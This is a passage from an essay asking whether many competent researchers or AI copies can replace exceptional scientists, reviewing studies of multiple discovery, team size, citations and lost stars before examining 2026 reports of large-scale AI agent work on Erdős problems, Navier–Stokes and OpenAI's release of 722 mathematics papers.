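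Failures complicate the comparison, because both sides leave out papers that nobody has cited. In Huang and Xie's data, uncited papers make up 39% of single-author papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Research done alone may therefore be more likely to fail. A developer with a million copies could accept many failures, as long as somebody could pick out the successes.

A developer could divide a million copies into 250,000 teams of four, so the choice between small and large teams matters less than it seems. James Evans recommended something similar for human science in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, saying that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely disconnected efforts. AI agents have already done well in separate small teams, at least on tasks that a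 program can score, but separating teams of copies doesn't make them think differently.

Copies may not share the incentives of small human teams either. Evans told Physics World that small teams have more to gain and less to lose from disruptive work, because they can't compete with large teams at building on existing ideas. Copies have no careers to protect, so they might be more willing to take risks. But they would still depend on whoever decides which projects get computing power. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers preferred safe proposals or applicants wrote proposals to suit them. A developer that gave computing power only to projects likely to succeed quickly could have the same effect on thousands of independent teams of copies.

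Even a developer willing to support unusual work would have trouble telling which teams to keep funding. If small teams' best papers take ten years or more to gain recognition, judging teams by early citations would favour the wrong projects. Fast copies could test and extend one another's ideas much sooner than people do, but only where the tests are quick.

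## Would the great discoveries have come without the great individuals?

Citation records show who made a breakthrough, but not what would have happened if that person had chosen another career. The case for a workforce of competent copies depends on whether somebody of ordinary ability would have made the same discovery a few years later, or whether it would have taken another genius.

### Discoveries in the air

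On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent application for the telephone, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes an essay by Brian Potter on how common such close races are. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiple discoveries, which are findings made independently by two or more people. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Even Francis Galton, who believed that genius runs in families, wrote in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that it was "notorious" that different people often make the same discovery at the same time.

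The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea furthest. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person is known to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

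In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton described a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many people to make them all. A genius is the "functional equivalent" of a large array of scientists with varying talent. This is close to the claim that numbers can replace ability. His best-known case was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that others also made. These 30 other scientists could between them have replaced that part of his work. But they included Cavendish, Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré, whose ability was well above that of the median competent professional.

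Others think that science depends on very few people. Nintil's blog essay *Newton hypothesis* cites two who hold this view. The physicist Lee Smolin estimated that perhaps two dozen theorists were pursuing their own ambitious programmes on quantum gravity and quantum theory. Donald Braben, who has written on research funding, assumed that about 300 researchers transformed science in the twentieth century. But Braben believes that almost every serious researcher is capable of a great discovery at some point, and that few take the risk. If he is right, a developer might get great discoveries from competent copies by giving them enough freedom.

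### What a list of multiples leaves out

A list of multiple discoveries proves that two people can independently find the same thing, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody compiled it from a complete set of discoveries. And once a discovery is public, other people stop looking for it, so we never learn whether someone else would soon have made it too.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Probability theory predicts that two men will choose the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. These figures closely match the 264 multiples Merton had collected, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. But the model also predicts that 368 apples will be chosen by only one man and another 368 by nobody. Many multiples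 can therefore occur even when more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade.

Merton was more careful than his slogan suggests. He noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people worked on it and failed. Nobody knew how many scientists had to work on a problem, or how competent they had to be, to make a solution likely within a given time. He concluded that funding bodies, which often try to avoid duplicated work, may reduce the chance that anyone solves a hard problem if they pay only one group to work on it.

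The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews later attempts to measure how common multiple discovery is across all research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

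If we apply Price's model to the protein figure, the average potential discovery has about 0.06 discoverers, and 94% of the discoveries within reach are not made in any one period. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because scientists abandon projects when they hear that a rival is ahead, and some discoveries attract far more people than others.

Clancy also estimated that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. But important ideas attract more people. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in their next five years, compared with 17 for the others. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that if a discovery's importance is clear in advance, someone else would probably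 make it, but that discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are more likely to be missed because few people look for them.

At 2.5% a year, the typical wait for a second discoverer is about 27 years. If 1,000 times as many people looked for the idea and their efforts were fully independent, the wait would be ten days. Even if adding researchers brought sharply diminishing returns, as some forecasters assume (a λ of 0.3), it would be only about three and a half years. Both estimates assume that the second discoverer would have been an ordinary researcher. If the whole 2.5% comes from a few exceptional people in the field, adding competent ones won't shorten the wait.

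Wars have occasionally separated scientists for long enough to show what each side finds alone. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and Clancy reports that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, which lasted much longer, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everybody in America who might help. Then a Soviet mathematician showed him that Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians had also done much less than expected in the areas that Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had opened up. These cases suggest that a whole country's mathematicians can miss an idea for decades. It's harder to say whether they lacked the ability or were working on other things.

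### Would somebody else have found general relativity?

People who argue that some ideas need a genius most often cite Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein wrote in 1955 that his earlier special theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of its mathematics. But Leopold Infeld, who worked with him in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein doubted anyone else would have found the general theory by then.

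The mathematician David Hilbert is the obvious candidate for a second discoverer. In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured at Göttingen on his unfinished theory of general relativity, and Hilbert began to work on it too. Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin on 25 November. Hilbert's paper, which also contains them, is dated 20 November, so for decades many historians thought that Hilbert had found them first.

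In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported in *Science* on the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915. The proofs did not contain the final equations in explicit form, and they included a restriction on the choice of coordinates that the published version of March 1916 dropped. Corry and his colleagues concluded that Hilbert had revised his paper after seeing Einstein's. But somebody had cut a piece out of the proofs, and a few scholars have argued that the equations were on it.

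Even if Hilbert did find the equations independently, that is weak evidence that others were close to finding the theory without Einstein. Einstein had begun in 1907 with the thought that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had decided to describe gravity with the geometry of curved spaces. Hilbert started from their work, so at most he duplicated the last step, and he was one of the best mathematicians alive.

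Still, several physicists besides Einstein saw that Newton's theory of gravity had to be replaced, because it has gravity act instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory simpler than the one Einstein eventually found, and he improved it over the next two years. It was consistent, but it predicted that gravity would not bend light, and it got the orbit of Mercury wrong. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Without Einstein, physicists would therefore have had a well-defined problem, a promising first attempt and a measurement that the attempt failed to explain.

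Without Einstein, physicists might also have reached the equations of general relativity by another route. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli worked out the equations for a kind of particle that could carry gravity. Between the 1950s and 1970 several physicists, including Richard Feynman, showed that a consistent theory of such a particle leads to Einstein's equations. Feynman introduced the argument in his lectures by imagining scientists on Venus who knew particle physics but not general relativity. These dates suggest a delay of around 40 or 50 years. But the physicists who found this route already knew which equations it should lead to, and Feynman and Pauli were themselves exceptional.

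A commenter under *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius*, a forum post that defends the importance of individuals, guessed that somebody else would have found relativity within 10 or 20 years. The commenter expected that person to be another genius, since "there are enough geniuses out there" once the necessary ideas exist. This also seems the most natural reading of the history, in which general relativity probably didn't depend on Einstein in particular, but every plausible replacement was also exceptional.

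### Do the best papers build on ordinary ones?

Ordinary researchers could be essential even if they never make a great discovery. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", as translated in The Spectator (1972). The claim that great scientists depend on a mass of average ones became known as the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis is that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists.

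Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the claim in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. Nintil reports that 60% of the citations went to researchers at the top nine departments, who made up 21% of physicists. 70% went to researchers with at least one honorific award, who made up 26%. Less important papers also relied heavily on this small elite. The Coles tentatively suggested that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down. They accepted that ordinary researchers sometimes make a necessary contribution. But they argued that many others could have made it, while someone like Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace.

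The most thorough later test is *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010). It analysed about 868,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references, and sorted both the papers and the works they cited by how often they had been cited. In all four broad fields, the most cited 1% of papers drew more on earlier top-1% work than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, but much smaller in the physical sciences and especially the social sciences.

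Famous papers might attract citations just because they are famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for most authors to know how well cited they would become. The results hardly changed.

But a share of citations is a poor measure of dependence. If a discovery needs nine famous results and one obscure measurement, 90% of its references go to the elite, but it would still fail without the measurement. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers cite much medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two critics of the Coles, argued that citations also leave out many influences. An author may cite one well-known paper and omit the ten lesser ones it built on.

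Stephen Cole later changed his mind about how many physicists the field needed. American universities hired many more new physicists in the mid-1960s than in the early 1970s. Cole and G. S. Meyer found in 1985 that the share whose work went on to be cited stayed about the same as hiring fell. It should have risen if the extra posts had been going to weaker people. Of the physicists who started between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in 11 years, but the number whose work was cited still grew in proportion to the number hired. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance does depend on how many people enter science.

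This supports hiring more people, but it doesn't carry over easily to copies. Each new physicist had different abilities, and universities couldn't tell in advance which ones would do important work, so a larger intake brought in more exceptional people as well as more ordinary ones. Another 1,000 copies of one model would all have the same abilities.

### What happens when leading scientists disappear

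Economists have studied cases in which outstanding scientists died for reasons unrelated to their research. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang examined the early, unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. They compared the stars' co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, weighted by quality, was 5% to 8% lower and never recovered. The effect was strongest among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, rather than those who had worked nearby, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

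*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole fields instead of co-authors, using the deaths of 452 stars who were still active. After a star died, collaborators again published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published roughly 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living leader of the field.

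The two results are compatible. A star helps close colleagues and may discourage everyone else, so a field can lose one and still do well. But neither study shows that a field would have done as well if its star had never worked in it. Most of the stars had already published the work that made them famous when they died, so newcomers could still build on it.

The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 was a much larger shock. About 14% of physicists, 13% of chemists and 19% of mathematicians at German universities lost their posts. Einstein was among those who left. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study several questions, and his answers at first seem to contradict each other.

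In a 2012 study he found no evidence that scientists who kept their jobs became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very eminent ones. In 2016 he found that losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's total output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the damage lasted for decades. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing a star did the most harm, because stars had attracted other good scientists. So the remaining professors worked about as well as before, but their departments couldn't replace the people who had gone.

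Students suffered more directly. Waldinger (2010) found that mathematics PhD students in a department whose professors were one standard deviation better were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors. Competent copies without access to exceptional people would miss this teaching, unless their training data includes the relevant skills. But a developer doesn't need a star to attract new staff, since it can start more copies.

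Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American chemists rose by 31% in the fields of émigrés from Nazi Germany, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from people new to those fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. The émigrés apparently showed others what was worth working on, and many less famous people could then contribute.

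In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule looked for exceptional people who never became scientists. They followed about 4,700 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Only about a fifth of them earned a PhD in mathematics. Each extra point on the 42-point contest was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with a PhD from one of the ten best mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40.

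Participants from low-income countries had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule infer that mathematics is losing discoveries because talented people don't get the chance to make them, and describe these people's ability as irreplaceable. The comparison with ordinary PhDs partly supports them, since years of professional training didn't close the gap. But nobody can know which theorems the missing mathematicians would have proved, or whether somebody else has since proved them.

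### Crowds against individuals

Large groups have occasionally taken on an exceptional person or problem. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game against the World Team, which voted on its moves, and each side had 24 hours per move. At the tenth move Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who was one of the team's young advisers, proposed an idea that strong players had not tried before, and it made the position unusually complicated. She and her helpers then collected and organised the crowd's analysis, and for most of the game the voters chose the move she recommended. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. He won, but later analysis suggested that the World Team could still have drawn deep in the endgame, by which time its coordination had begun to break down.

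The crowd played well, as Yudkowsky argued, but it had grandmasters to advise it, chess computers to check its ideas and a gifted organiser, Krush. Without somebody like her, thousands of voters would probably have chosen natural-looking moves that didn't fit together.

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, who had won a Fields Medal, asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics in public. Participants in the first Polymath project looked for a simpler proof of a theorem about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The theorem says that if the board has enough dimensions, anyone who occupies a fixed share of its squares must complete a line. Within about six weeks, 27 people had written some 800 comments and found the main ideas of a proof.

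That was much faster than Gowers had expected, but the conditions were favourable. Other mathematicians had already proved the theorem by a harder method in 1991, so the participants knew it was true. Gowers also suggested a strategy at the start, and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, was among the most active participants. The project shows that a group can speed up exceptional mathematicians, but not that a group can succeed without them.

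The fifth Polymath project came closer to testing that. In 2010 it took on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question from the 1930s about whether an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s can stay balanced when sampled at every regular interval. The participants ran many computer experiments and reduced the question to another one, but got stuck. In 2015 a reader of Tao's blog suggested that a recent advance in number theory might be relevant. Tao soon solved the problem by combining that advance with the group's reduction, so the solution required both the crowd's contributions and one exceptional person who saw how to use them.

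Polymath8 started from one person's proof. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two, but nobody has proved it. Until 2013 nobody had even proved that some fixed gap, however large, occurs infinitely often. That spring Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, did so after years of working alone, by showing that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. Experts had known since 2005 that improving an existing method would give such a result, but they had not managed to improve it.

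Tao and others then launched Polymath8 to reduce Zhang's number. Within about two months the group had brought it down to 4,680, mostly by improving each stage of the argument separately. In November James Maynard, working alone, found a different and simpler method that gave 600. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time. Maynard then joined the project, which reached 246 in 2014, and nobody has improved on that since.

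The group cut the bound by a factor of about 15,000 in two months, and a workforce of fast copies would probably be very good at such improvements. But individuals made both changes of method, and the second person to discover one of them was Tao, an exceptional mathematician. Zhang's career complicates this account, because his publication record before 2013 would have placed him well below a competent researcher. A developer who chose people to imitate by their published success would have left him out.

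### Do people give geniuses too much credit?

Chris Hallquist argued in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* that people habitually credit individuals with the work of groups. Films often have one clever character who does all the science. The philosopher Saul Kripke said he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb, although Einstein's theory was only one early step toward it. Thomas Edison depended on the staff of his Menlo Park laboratory, which some historians regard as his most important invention. Hallquist suggested that the habit goes back to a time when one person, or at most a small band, could produce any major achievement.

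He also pointed out that Nobel Prizes have increasingly gone to two or three people at once. A prize can't go to more than three, so the award for the Higgs boson honoured two theorists who predicted the particle and none of the many experimenters who found it. This is good evidence that modern discoveries need a lot of people. It doesn't show that any of those people could be replaced by someone less able, because a project may need an exceptional worker as well as thousands of competent ones.

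Hallquist was really arguing against Yudkowsky's view that a small organisation with the right people could build human-level AI before large ones. One commenter replied that the easiest way to build it was probably "to just throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", without any deep new insight. Very large companies now build the leading AI systems, which supports Hallquist and the commenter on this point. But those companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

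One reader dismissed his explanation, a story about early humans, as the kind anyone could invent for any habit. Another replied that his main argument didn't depend on it. Several people thought the answer varied by field. One said that physics and number theory had become much harder since 1940, while psychology might have become easier because its tools had improved. Another suggested that extra researchers help most when a problem needs several separate insights, and that individuals do best when someone has to hold a large, complicated problem whole in mind. A third thought that mathematics relied on lone geniuses far more than the sciences did.

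Hallquist ended his November 2013 post by asking how likely anyone thought it was that the next big thing in science would come from a 26-year-old who published a few single-author papers in the year he got his PhD, as Einstein had in 1905. That same month Maynard, who was 26 and had finished his doctorate that year, released his single-author paper on the gaps between primes.

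## What have large numbers of AI research agents achieved so far?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled a famous question about fluid flow. In October it released 722 mathematical papers that one of its models had produced. Neither result directly tests whether competent copies can replace a genius, because today's models are not pure imitation learners, and in parts of mathematics the best ones are now more able than a competent professional. When thousands of copies of such a model succeed, it may be more because each copy is so able than because there are so many.

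We can separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of extra work only by holding one of them fixed. If several models try the same problems on the same budget, any difference in their results comes from ability. If one model gets more attempts or more time, the difference comes from the extra work. Company announcements seldom allow either comparison. Drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but not failures and often leave out the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Companies also often omit the cost, and they don't publish the prompts, so readers can't rule out that a mathematician steered the model.

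### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones and left out any whose solution would not merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof in a formal language called Lean, so that a proof checker can verify it.

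Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems across all its attempts.

| Problem | What Astra showed, roughly | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
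|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be packed more tightly than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network that is very nearly two-colourable needs at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Sums of pairs from a large set of numbers involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
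| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate for some forbidden pattern in a network | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 gives an idea of the standard. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The aim is to find n whole numbers, with the largest as small as possible, such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. For n = 4, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 are better because the largest is 7. If the numbers are powers of two, the largest is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős believed that the fraction could not fall below some fixed limit above zero. Astra proved that it can be made arbitrarily small if n is large enough.

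### Better models against more money

Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, but this could be luck. If all five models had been equally likely to solve each of the two problems, Astra would have been the one to solve both in one case out of 25. The repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, for less than $300 each time. The other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight times. Astra also had fewer tokens to work with than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its price per token is about twice as high.

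That is a clear advantage for the better model, but it doesn't show how many copies of a weaker one would make up for it. Eight failures are compatible with any average success rate from zero to about 30% per attempt. At 30%, ten attempts would nearly always solve the problem. Epoch AI gave extra attempts only to Astra, so nobody knows what $200,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol would have achieved. That comparison matters most for a workforce of competent copies, and it would be fairly cheap to make.

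Spending more on one model produced more solutions, but at a higher cost per solution. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and yielded two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and yielded five, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Eleven times the money produced 2.5 times as many solutions, which would fit the number of solutions growing as spending to the power 0.38. This exponent is within the range that forecasters assume for λ, but Epoch AI chose the extra attempts unsystematically, and two totals are far too few to estimate a trend.

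Some of this gain came from longer attempts rather than more attempts. Epoch AI budgeted $300 per attempt, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the test. Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as a stand-in, and the unsuccessful attempts actually cost about $550. Astra solved problem 1 during that first run for $405, but Epoch AI left it out of the score because it had exceeded the budget. The solutions to problems 548 and 571 also cost more than $300. Since no $300 attempt solved any of the three extra problems, they might have stayed unsolved if Epoch AI had only repeated the original run many times.

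Most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, two to five at each, and all the attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. Some of the problems may be only slightly too hard for this model, and there may be others it can't solve however much is spent.

The successful attempts varied more than one might expect from copies. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four solutions of problem 126 also contain three. The two solutions of problem 1 were essentially the same.

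Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, whether by Astra or by others. OpenAI's October release included a newer model's solutions to many of the 12 that Astra had not solved. On average, that model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On these problems, waiting two months for a better model achieved more than spending another $200,000 on the old one. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI has not published its failed attempts and did not work under Epoch AI's rules.

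### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer, as it did for six other problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can occur.

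International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI started with a related question about the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it encouraged different groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. One of the groups that received these insights found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

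The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or 13 million tokens per agent. If every agent worked the whole time, that is about 40 tokens a second, close to the speed Finnveden assumed for his half a million copies. Their 880,000 hours of work would take one full-time worker about 440 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

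This is the largest known case of agents working together on one piece of mathematics, and it shows that many agents together can make progress on a problem people had failed to solve for decades. It is unknown how much the number of agents contributed. Axios quotes OpenAI calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and the company has not reported what one agent, or 100, would have done with the same problem. Sharing probably helped, since the successful group relied on insights from others. But more than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no other prize problem solved that month.

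The agents also had human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The effort began after the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour was wrong, but it gave OpenAI a reason to think these problems could now be solved. Without it, few mathematicians would have risked millions of dollars on one.

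### Four thousand problems at once

For its October release, OpenAI instead gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. If the failed attempts took as much computing as the successful ones, all the attempts together would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the same rough prices, which is less than the estimate for Navier–Stokes alone.

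Human mathematicians are too few to try everything, so in any one period they probably leave most of the discoveries within their reach unmade. Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems AI solved before August were of this kind. People had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward variations on known methods. In an earlier sweep, an AI agent tried all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available in one public collection and resolved nine. Competent copies would presumably do well at such work, and the more copies there are, the less they need to know in advance which problems are easy.

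The October release also includes results that are hard to explain by saying that mathematicians had neglected the problems. Its most famous paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, unproved since 1859, says that all the important zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip where they must lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x to the power 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the hypothesis is true.

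This result was also an exception because, as Leech and colleagues note, it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. They infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Most of the other results needed only one able model working alone on each problem for a while.

### Are the results correct?

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 papers. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs on this scale are normal in mathematical research.

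About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. The rest depend on human checking, which has been slow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

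Fast copies of a researcher could build many results on top of one another before anyone had checked the first. One of the October papers answers a famous question about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. People also build on unproved claims, but they usually take years, which gives others time to find the mistakes. Formal proof removes most of this danger in mathematics, but few other sciences have anything like it.

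A formal proof can still leave doubts, because somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one people care about. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had done this for the release as a whole. They worry less about the zeta function result, whose statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

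### Are they original?

Mathematicians' opinions of the October papers vary widely. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.

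A result can be important without containing an important new idea. The zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one mathematician whom Leech and colleagues cite saw little new in it. Another, Frank Calegari, called it a strong result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both can be right, in which case experts had the necessary tools for some time but did not see how to combine them. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly say that even a famously hard Erdős problem may be solvable with a small change to known methods that everybody had missed.

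If many celebrated results need only an unusual combination of known methods, a large workforce could find them by trying many combinations, without exceptional insight. But the October papers came from a model that is very good at mathematics, and nobody has shown that a merely competent one would find the same combinations with more attempts.

Mathematicians also pose problems, and Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the right statement of a lemma than to prove it. Their benchmark supplies the statements, so it can't test whether AI can discover them. The October release might offer some evidence, because several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself. They told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific,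 or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have asked them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

OpenAI has since claimed three still larger results, but it is too early to rely on any of them. On 26 October it announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. It also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are checking the disproof. The third result, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists examine it.

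### Who supplied the idea?

In some of the best-known AI discoveries, people had already done much of the work. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were studying a problem closely related to Navier–Stokes, and their work had started the rumour. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, though it recognises that they solved the related problem first.

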